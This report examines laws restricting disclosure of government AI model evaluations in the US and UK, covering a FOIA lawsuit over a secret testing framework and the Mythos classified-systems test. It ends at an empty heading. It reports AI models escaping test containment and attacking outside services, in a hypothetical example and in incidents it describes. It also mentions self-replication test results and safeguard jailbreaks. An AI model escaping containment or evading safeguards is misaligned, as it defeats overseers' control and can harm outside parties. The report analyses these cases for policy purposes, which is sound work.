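# Legal restrictions on disclosing government evaluations of AI models and their effect on incident reporting

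## Government evaluations of AI models and the rules that keep them from the public

A government evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities or safeguards that a public body runs or commissions, together with the results. Most such tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and many take place before the developer releases the model. Evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it could break into a computer network, and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards. Governments publish some of the results and withhold others. Several bodies of law determine the consequences for anyone who reveals the withheld results, and they also affect someone who only wants to report that a test went wrong.

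Much of the vocabulary comes from private testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates pre-deployment evaluation, which usually works on unfinished versions of a model, from post-deployment evaluation of a model already in use. It also distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and see only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access extends to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the development documents. The paper leaves out government regulators, but its terms apply equally well to government tests. Evaluators with deeper access have more of the developer's secrets in their files.

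### Who runs the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, is Britain's main tester of AI models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its tests include question sets that software can mark, long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, simulated networks for a model to attack, and attempts by specialists to get past a model's safeguards. Success on its self-replication tests, which measure skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But most of the published results are aggregates, and AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers. It also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

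The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This report calls it CAISI, still the more familiar name, both before and after the latest change. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

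CAISI leads the unclassified tests. Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also has it conduct evaluations with the intelligence agencies and with the Departments of Defense and Energy, the second of which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, a role of its own: its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. The method for measuring a model's cyber capabilities is classified under the order, and so is the threshold for coverage, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). (On the method, Fortune describes classification as something the order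 allows, where Axios treats it as settled.)

Other governments also have institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network that compares testing methods. They include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

### How developers give access

Neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to submit models before release, so government access depends on agreements with developers. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* includes a White House statement calling the June order a way for companies "to voluntarily share" models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain had announced no compulsory testing by August 2026. The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, does contain evaluation duties.

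The American series began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that promised access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST declined to share the memoranda, so the terms of access were confidential before there were any evaluation results. Its spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

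In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it can do without them. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Testing one model can therefore produce both classified and unclassified results.

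The White House finished a further framework around 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from the June order, which prescribed its contents. According to Axios, the order called for terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure when the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before release. It also called for the selection of "trusted partners" who would get early access too.

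Developers can still refuse to submit a model for evaluation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not confirm the reason, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic feared a leak. But an agency that disclosed a developer's secrets might lose access to its next model, which gives the agency a motive for confidentiality regardless of what the law requires.

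Several organisations hold evaluation results or related material. The agency that ran the test shares its findings with the developer so that the developer can repair its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also shares findings with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Outside firms hold material too. Scale AI, a data company, built a test of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the data has to stay out of circulation because models learn from widely distributed tests, a reason for secrecy unrelated to national security or trade secrets.

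### Four kinds of restriction

People tend to call all of this "secrecy", but four separate kinds of restriction are at work.

Criminal secrecy laws punish people for revealing information, regardless of their contracts. The main American statute, the Espionage Act, protects national defense information. The courts define that category, and it is not identical to classified information, which a government has formally marked as secret because its release would harm national security. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, guilt often depends on whether the disclosure was damaging, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause a harm listed in the Act. A person convicted under either statute can be sent to prison.

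Duties to protect a company's confidential information exist for the company's benefit. When a developer shares secrets with evaluators, these duties may come from the testing agreement, a statute that binds officials, or the general law of trade secrets. The company's usual remedy is a court order against the disclosure or damages for its loss. Some statutes also make it an offence for an official to reveal business secrets.

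An employment contract binds only the people who signed it, but it can forbid them to disclose a wide range of information, including facts that no secrecy statute protects and that have no value to competitors. The usual penalty for a breach is dismissal, though the employer may also sue. Civil servants owe similar duties under their terms of service.

A government's refusal to publish is a weaker restriction. The agency only keeps a document or turns down a request for it. Asked in Parliament whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as Hindustan Times' *White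 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. Neither step by itself made it a crime to reveal anything, but the government can withhold information this way even when nobody has classified it. A White House spokesperson defended the practice in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

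An outsider can sue for access to such a document. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the American nonprofit requested the August framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and sued on 1 September 2026. The first response was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

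The group wanted the rules for testing and had not asked for test results, but the government's grounds show how the restrictions overlap. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the index of withheld records, which invokes four of the Act's exemptions:

- Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, so a person who leaked a record in this group might also face the criminal secrecy laws.
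- Exemption 3 borrows a secrecy rule from another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government applied it, along with Exemptions 1 and 3, to 28 messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners, because the names came from confidential customer lists.
- Exemption 5 covers internal advice and deliberation. It was the only ground for withholding a draft executive order.

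An exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not, on its own, forbid anyone to reveal it. An official who leaked the draft order would probably break workplace rules but could not be imprisoned under Exemption 5. The framework is a harder case because the government claimed Exemption 1 for it in October, although Axios had reported in August that the June order did not designate it as classified. Someone who had a copy of the framework that summer could not have told from the order alone which restriction applied. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

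### Three positions

The consequences also depend on who reveals the information. Officials and contractors receive it through government work, and company employees receive it from the developer. Publishers, such as reporters and news outlets, usually receive it from one of these people and have not promised confidentiality to the government or the developer. The table outlines the possible consequences, without accounting for any whistleblower protection.

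| Restriction | Official or contractor | Company employee | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal secrecy law | Prison; loss of post and security clearance | Prison is possible, above all if the secrets came from classified testing | Some statutes reach anyone who passes secrets on; their use against the press is contested |
| Duty to protect company information | Dismissal; under some statutes, prosecution | Damages or a court order; prosecution in serious cases | The company may seek damages or a court order |
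| Employment contract or terms of service | Dismissal or lesser discipline | Dismissal; damages | None, since the publisher signed nothing |
| Refusal to publish | None from the refusal itself | None from the refusal itself | None; the publisher may sue for access |

An engineer at a private testing firm may owe duties under a contract with the firm and, if they hold a security clearance, under criminal law.

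### Reporting an incident and telling the public

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside its set limits. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a May 2026 workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. It treats information sharing separately, as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

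A law may forbid an official to give a document to a reporter but allow the same official to give it to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a regulator or a legislative committee. A recipient to whom the law allows a person to report a secret is called an authorised channel. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, but this does not necessarily protect the employee from prosecution. Not every secrecy law has a public-interest defence, which would let a defendant argue that the benefit to the public outweighed the harm.

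The authority that receives an incident report may keep it secret, so the public may never hear of an incident that an employee reported correctly. A newspaper may also reveal an incident without the technical details ever reaching the engineers who could fix the fault.

### The example report

A hypothetical document makes the laws easier to compare. Suppose a government agency tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The testers run it in a closed test environment, a group of computers with no route to the internet, and give it a hacking exercise. The model finds a weakness in the software that isolates the environment and uses it to reach outside machines before the testers shut the model down.

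The agency writes a report in two parts. Part A is one page and states that an unreleased model left its test environment. Part B gives the technical details of the weakness the model exploited, including the software at fault and the steps the model took.

eWeek describes two real incidents from 2026 that resemble this example. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in evaluation infrastructure during a cyber test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 August Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test by Irregular, a security firm, had let a model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. The developers disclosed these incidents themselves, whereas in the example a government agency holds the finding and has not published it.

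Publishing Part A would tell readers that the containment failed but give an attacker very little to use. Part B contains what an engineer needs to repair the flaw, and an attacker could use the same information until the flaw is fixed. Part B may also show how the developer or the agency builds its test systems, which a company could regard as a trade secret.

Three people hold copies of the report: an official who worked on the test, an employee of the developer who received it so that the company could respond, and a reporter who got it from a source. The official and the employee could each take it to an authority, to the press or to nobody, and the reporter could publish part A, part B or both. The example leaves open whether the agency has classified the report. Several of the laws depend on whether it is classified, and the answer could differ between the two parts. Each later case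 applies its own law to these copies.

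## How the United States withdrew evaluation results from publication in 2026

Before June 2026, CAISI published some of its evaluations. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI published the first on 30 September 2025 and the second, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote that this work showed how Chinese models compare with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

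The agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House could therefore stop CAISI from publishing without changing those agreements.

The United States reportedly withdrew evaluation results from publication in early June 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the newspaper's account came from multiple people familiar with the matter, so the public evidence for the halt comes from anonymous sources. On 26 June Budd wrote about the halt to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael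 Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to let it publish "to the extent possible".

CAISI has contributed to at least one public release since then, the Scale AI chemistry test that FedScoop reported on in October. That release does not show whether the June instruction still stands, because the White House had reportedly stopped CAISI's reports on the capabilities of leading models, and a new test is a different product.

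### What the June order classifies

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention CAISI or forbid it from publishing. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gives the main responsibility to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order divides their work into a part labeled classified and a part without that label.

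Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring different models. The NSA director uses the scores in deciding which models are covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The text gives the director only the decision on coverage, though Budd read this passage as leaving decisions about sharing to the director too.

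Section 3(b), which does not contain the word "classified", requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It provides for 30 days of government access before the trusted partners receive the model. The public may have to wait longer, so a government test can end well before most people can use the model.

The confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in section 3(b) are conditions on the government's access to a model and do not settle who may publish the results. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or even disclose that a company took part. A company can still disclose its participation voluntarily, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did in September when he said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review.

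If the NSA scores a model using the classified benchmark and classifies the score, an official who leaks it breaks the terms of their security clearance and risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors would still have to show that the score is national defense information. The official also has fewer places to report a problem, because anyone who receives the report normally needs a clearance too.

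Suppose instead that CAISI tests the same model under a voluntary agreement and nobody classifies the result. Prosecutors would find an Espionage Act case much harder to bring. The main restrictions would then be the agency's workplace rules, the developer's nondisclosure terms and the laws that protect trade secrets. (Whether staff may reveal unclassified results despite those restrictions is a separate question of whistleblower law.)

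The boundary between the two sections is also uncertain. Section 3(a) covers only cyber capabilities, so a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon falls outside it, although officials might classify that result on other grounds. Even if the testing process is classified, not every score necessarily is. If the agencies share assessments with researchers who have no clearance, they will need an unclassified version. The White House intends to give the coverage criteria and the testing method only to developers and researchers who need them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios' reporting.

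### A finished framework that the public could not read

The White House arranged a meeting with technology companies on 4 August to discuss the finished section 3(b) framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Some of the contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which drew on Politico's reporting. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. Three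 of the companies that the framework would affect therefore influenced its terms before the public knew them.

By then, the government had also shown that a finding about a model could lead to restrictions on it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, officials had reportedly learned that users could get past the models' safeguards. The department first restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners it did not name, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

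### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Those events were among the reasons that the nonprofit Protect Democracy gave for its request under the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August it sent the same letter to the Office of the National Cyber Director, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms of participation, the companies involved and the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the government launched in July under another section of the June order.

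In its *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy relied on the difference between sections 3(a) and 3(b). It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for coverage, and asked only for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". Even a complete victory would not have made any test results public.

The first dispute was about timing. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, but a requester who shows an urgent need to inform the public can ask for faster treatment. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer the request for faster treatment within the ten days the law allows.

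Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed with the complaint, asked the court to order faster processing. Its lawyers argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the review could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. They also pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a failure that outside researchers were trying to understand without knowing whether the government's review tested for it.

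The 132 heavily redacted pages from OSTP arrived by 15 September. Marcus could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

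The cyber director's office issued the 30 October refusal on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny described what the government had found in each category. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version. The remaining records are the messages about trusted partners. The government listed nothing that it described as terms for GOLD EAGLE.

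Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the refusal by 6 November. Later that month, the White House replaced Cairncross, who had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### The exemptions and their weak points

The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the agency has to justify its refusal if the requester sues. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever else it can reasonably separate. The list that the government supplied in October is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case. It describes each withheld record and the grounds for withholding it, so that the requester can challenge those grounds.

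Exemption 1 applies only if an executive order sets the criteria for keeping the information secret and officials have properly classified the record under that order. According to the October letter, disclosure of the withheld material "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August about unclassified material. Officials may have classified the document later, it may repeat details of the classified benchmark, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. Judges usually give weight to an agency's account of a security risk, so the remark alone may not defeat the claim.

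Exemption 3 depends on the other statute that the government invokes, and the Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, so a company's report of a software flaw easily fits. The framework and the list of trusted partners fit less easily, because the framework is a set of rules for reviewing models and the list does not describe a threat. The government would have to show that the Act covers both.

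Exemption 4 protects commercial information only if the government obtained it from an outside source. A developer's customer list could easily qualify, but the government wrote the messages about trusted partners. Protect Democracy could argue that the decision to clear a partner was the government's own, even if a company first supplied the partner's name.

**Exemption 5** covers material that a privilege would protect in a lawsuit. The government invoked three privileges:

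- The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that come before a decision. It suits the draft executive order better than the framework, which the White House had called complete.
- The attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. The draft order reportedly includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.
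- The presidential communications privilege protects the advice that a president receives, and it can extend to final documents.

The administration has used presidential privilege elsewhere. In November the Justice Department refused to release a memo in which Pam Bondi, then attorney general, gave a legal justification for accepting a jet from Qatar. A White House official called the refusal "standard procedure" for cabinet memos that advise the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). However, officials wrote the AI framework for use with developers, three of whom had commented on a draft, so the government would have trouble presenting it purely as advice to the president.

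### Arguments over secret tests

The administration has not explained its secrecy in much detail. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Commentators have made most of the specific arguments for keeping the tests private.

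One reason for withholding evaluation results is that a published benchmark could help attackers. Campus Technology warned that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Someone training a model to break into networks needs to measure its progress, and a government benchmark would supply tasks and a scoring method. This is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but a much weaker one to hide a one-line result, the names of the agencies involved or the procedure for an appeal.

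Another argument is that early access gives officials time to strengthen government networks before an adversary has a similar tool. Semafor argued that the main use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The same column compared secret AI tests unfavourably with the public standards for medicines and cars. The America First Policy Institute wants the government to also see models that companies use only internally, which it estimated were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026.

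But this advantage fades. Once a developer releases the model, anyone with access can study what it does, and once engineers fix a weakness, an attacker gains little from reading about it. The argument is therefore stronger for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy. It also depends on the government keeping the files safe. The Congressional Research Service noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

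The critics are asking for less than full publication. On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, called for a public framework and gave the administration 30 days to explain how it would decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The senators wanted an unclassified reply but accepted that it might need a classified annex. They also worried that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. Budd, who had also raised China, valued CAISI's reports because they exposed the flaws in Chinese models.

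Londoño (2026) made a broader objection in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He argued that evaluations exist to let someone other than the developer check the developer's safety claims. If the public cannot see the criteria or the outcome, it has to trust both the company and the White House, and it cannot rule out favouritism. He accepted secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but wanted the government to protect those with targeted restrictions and to publish the criteria and definitions.

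The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also urged the White House to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The attacker argument is a weak answer to this objection, since a legal opinion on the government's authority need not contain any hacking techniques.

Campus Technology pointed out that a business buying a reviewed model will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how the model compares with others. A secret review could still make the model safer if the developer fixes what the testers find, but it does little to help the buyer choose between products.

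### The two parts of the example report

The arguments for secrecy apply very differently to the two parts of the example report. The argument about attackers barely applies to Part A. A foreign government might learn something about American capabilities from it, but the July incident had already shown that a model could escape a test and attack an outside company. Part A would add little to what that incident revealed, and it would give developers who run similar tests a reason to check their own containment.

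The argument that publication would help attackers is strongest for Part B, since other testers may use the same faulty software. Publishing Part B before the software is repaired could lead to the attacks that the testers wanted to prevent. But the software's maker and everyone else who relies on the software need Part B immediately, so the agency could send it to them privately and publish a version after the repair.

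OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a developer can publish a lot after an incident. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, on why its safeguards had failed and what it planned to change. Two outside groups published their own analysis the same day. But OpenAI was describing its own systems and could decide what to reveal. A government agency holding Part B might have promised the developer to keep such details confidential.

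Londoño's approach would publish Part A and restrict Part B. Budd's request is consistent with this, since he asked for publication only as far as possible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's objection concerns the rules and their legal basis, so it does not directly help a reader get either part.

The outcome of a Freedom of Information Act request for the report would probably depend on whether the report was classified. If it was not, the agency could defend withholding Part B under Exemption 4, because Part B may reveal how the developer builds its test systems. Exemption 3 might cover the software flaw if a company had reported it under the 2015 Act. Part A would be much harder to withhold, because it is a statement of fact, which fits the deliberative process privilege poorly, and it does not name the developer or reveal a trade secret. The agency's duty to separate exempt material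 from the rest would favour releasing that page alone.

If the test belonged to the classified process under section 3(a), the agency could claim Exemption 1 for both parts. The requester would then have to persuade a judge that officials had no proper basis for classifying Part A.

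## How the Mythos test on classified systems became public

In June 2026 a senator revealed the result of a government evaluation that the NSA had not published. The evaluation tested Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, against the government's classified computer systems.

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April and restricted access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations look for flaws in important software before attackers find them. The programme later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). Two sources told the news site Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials soon told Bloomberg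 that the NSA was testing it on Microsoft software, but they did not describe any bugs it had found, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. By June, the public had still not seen any results.

### The senator's account and the official's account

On 11 June, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the test at a Senate Banking Committee hearing. He said that within hours Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists an open session with four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations, none of whom represented the NSA.

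The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June. About a week later, social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests and that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours. But this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

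| | Warner, 11 June | Official, 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | What Rudd told him | Unknown, since the official spoke anonymously |
| What Mythos did | Broke into systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| Extent | Almost all classified systems | Certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems |
| Time | Hours | Hours to identify them; no time given for exploiting them |
| Setting | No detail in the quoted remark | A testing exercise under Project Glasswing |

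A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. To exploit it, the attacker needs a method that works on the actual system, where other defences may block the attack. A model that finds a flaw by reading a program's code has therefore not yet broken into a system.

Both accounts could be true. The official denied that finding flaws within hours meant exploiting them within hours, but did not deny that Mythos eventually got into some systems. Warner may also have used "broke into" loosely, or Rudd may have described the result loosely to him. The official's account is more precise about the result, but the official's job, knowledge of the test and motives are unknown. Warner's account is second-hand, though both he and his source are named.

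The official and the senator agree that a test took place and that Mythos produced results within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Nobody has claimed that an outsider used Mythos to compromise a real government system.

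### What a reader cannot check

The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), written before the official spoke, found no incident report, technical bulletin or independent confirmation of the method or the systems involved.

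Without such a document, a reader cannot tell what "almost all" means. It could refer to the NSA's systems or to the whole government's, and the testers may have tried only a few. The starting conditions matter as much, because an attacker who begins with a password and a copy of the source code has a far easier task than one who begins outside the network. Neither account describes those conditions or how much the human testers helped.

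Commentators guessed at some of the missing details. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* stated his opinion as fact, and added that the other tools were defensive and the conditions simulated. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post, argued that the NSA had probably attacked replicas of its networks. The official mentioned no replicas. The difference matters because a replica may lack the monitoring and staff that would catch an intruder on a live network.

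The public accounts also don't compare Mythos with other models or with human testers. More than 100 security experts and executives, who were asking the government to lift its export controls on Anthropic's models, wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. If they are right, the test may have revealed more about the weakness of the government's systems than about Mythos. Publishing a baseline would help settle this without disclosing any vulnerabilities. The accounts also omit whether the agencies have repaired the flaws, which is probably the most important fact for safety.

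### Whether the result was classified

Neither account establishes that the result was classified. Although the systems were classified, a statement about a classified system is not automatically classified. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information about vulnerabilities in systems related to national security. Details of the flaws would easily fit that category, and a summary of the result might too. But an official still has to decide to classify the information, and nobody has produced a marked document or an NSA statement that it had classified the result.

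A White House spokesperson said that specific details of the jailbreak that bypasses Fable 5's safeguards were classified, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026). That claim does not extend to the NSA's test of Mythos.

Coverage of Warner's remark and the official's account mentioned no leak inquiry into either. An inquiry could exist without being public, so this does not show that the government approved of the disclosures. The administration had threatened leakers a month earlier, and in October the FBI arrested a CIA contractor, Ian Brinksman, over other disclosures.

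### The senator and the Speech or Debate Clause

Warner had the strongest legal protection of anyone involved. Under the Speech or Debate Clause in Article I of the Constitution, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. The clause keeps prosecutors and private litigants from using a member's legislative acts against that member. It covers committee hearings as well as floor debates.

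The leading case on secret documents is *Gravel v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1972. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a night meeting of his subcommittee, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed 47 volumes of it in the public record. He then allegedly arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print them. A grand jury investigating how the papers had become public summoned Gravel's aide Leonard Rodberg, and Gravel tried to stop the questioning.

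The Court held that the Clause protected Gravel for what he did at the meeting, even though the documents were classified. It also protected Rodberg for work that would have been a legislative act if Gravel had done it himself. But the Court did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not essential to the Senate's deliberations.

Under this ruling, prosecutors could not charge Warner over what he said at the hearing, whether or not it was classified. He spoke in an open session, on the subject of the hearing, and in support of a change in the law. Repeating the claim in a television interview would be riskier. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause did not cover a senator's press releases and newsletters, even when they repeated what he had said in Congress.

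The Senate can still punish its own members. The 1976 resolution that created the Intelligence Committee requires the Senate's ethics committee to investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence information, and penalties can include expulsion. The same resolution lets the Intelligence Committee vote to release classified information after giving the president a chance to object. Warner may not have needed this procedure, because he may have had permission to speak or the information may not have been classified.

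The Clause does not protect a senator's source. In *Gravel* the Court allowed the grand jury to ask the aide about possible crimes by other people, including some questions about preparations for the meeting. An employee who illegally gave a senator a secret document could face prosecution even if the senator could not. Rudd was in a much safer position because federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, so the head of the NSA can normally brief a committee's vice chair on a classified test. If that is how Warner learned of the result, it became public without anyone breaking a criminal law.

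### The official, the news agency and the Anthropic employee

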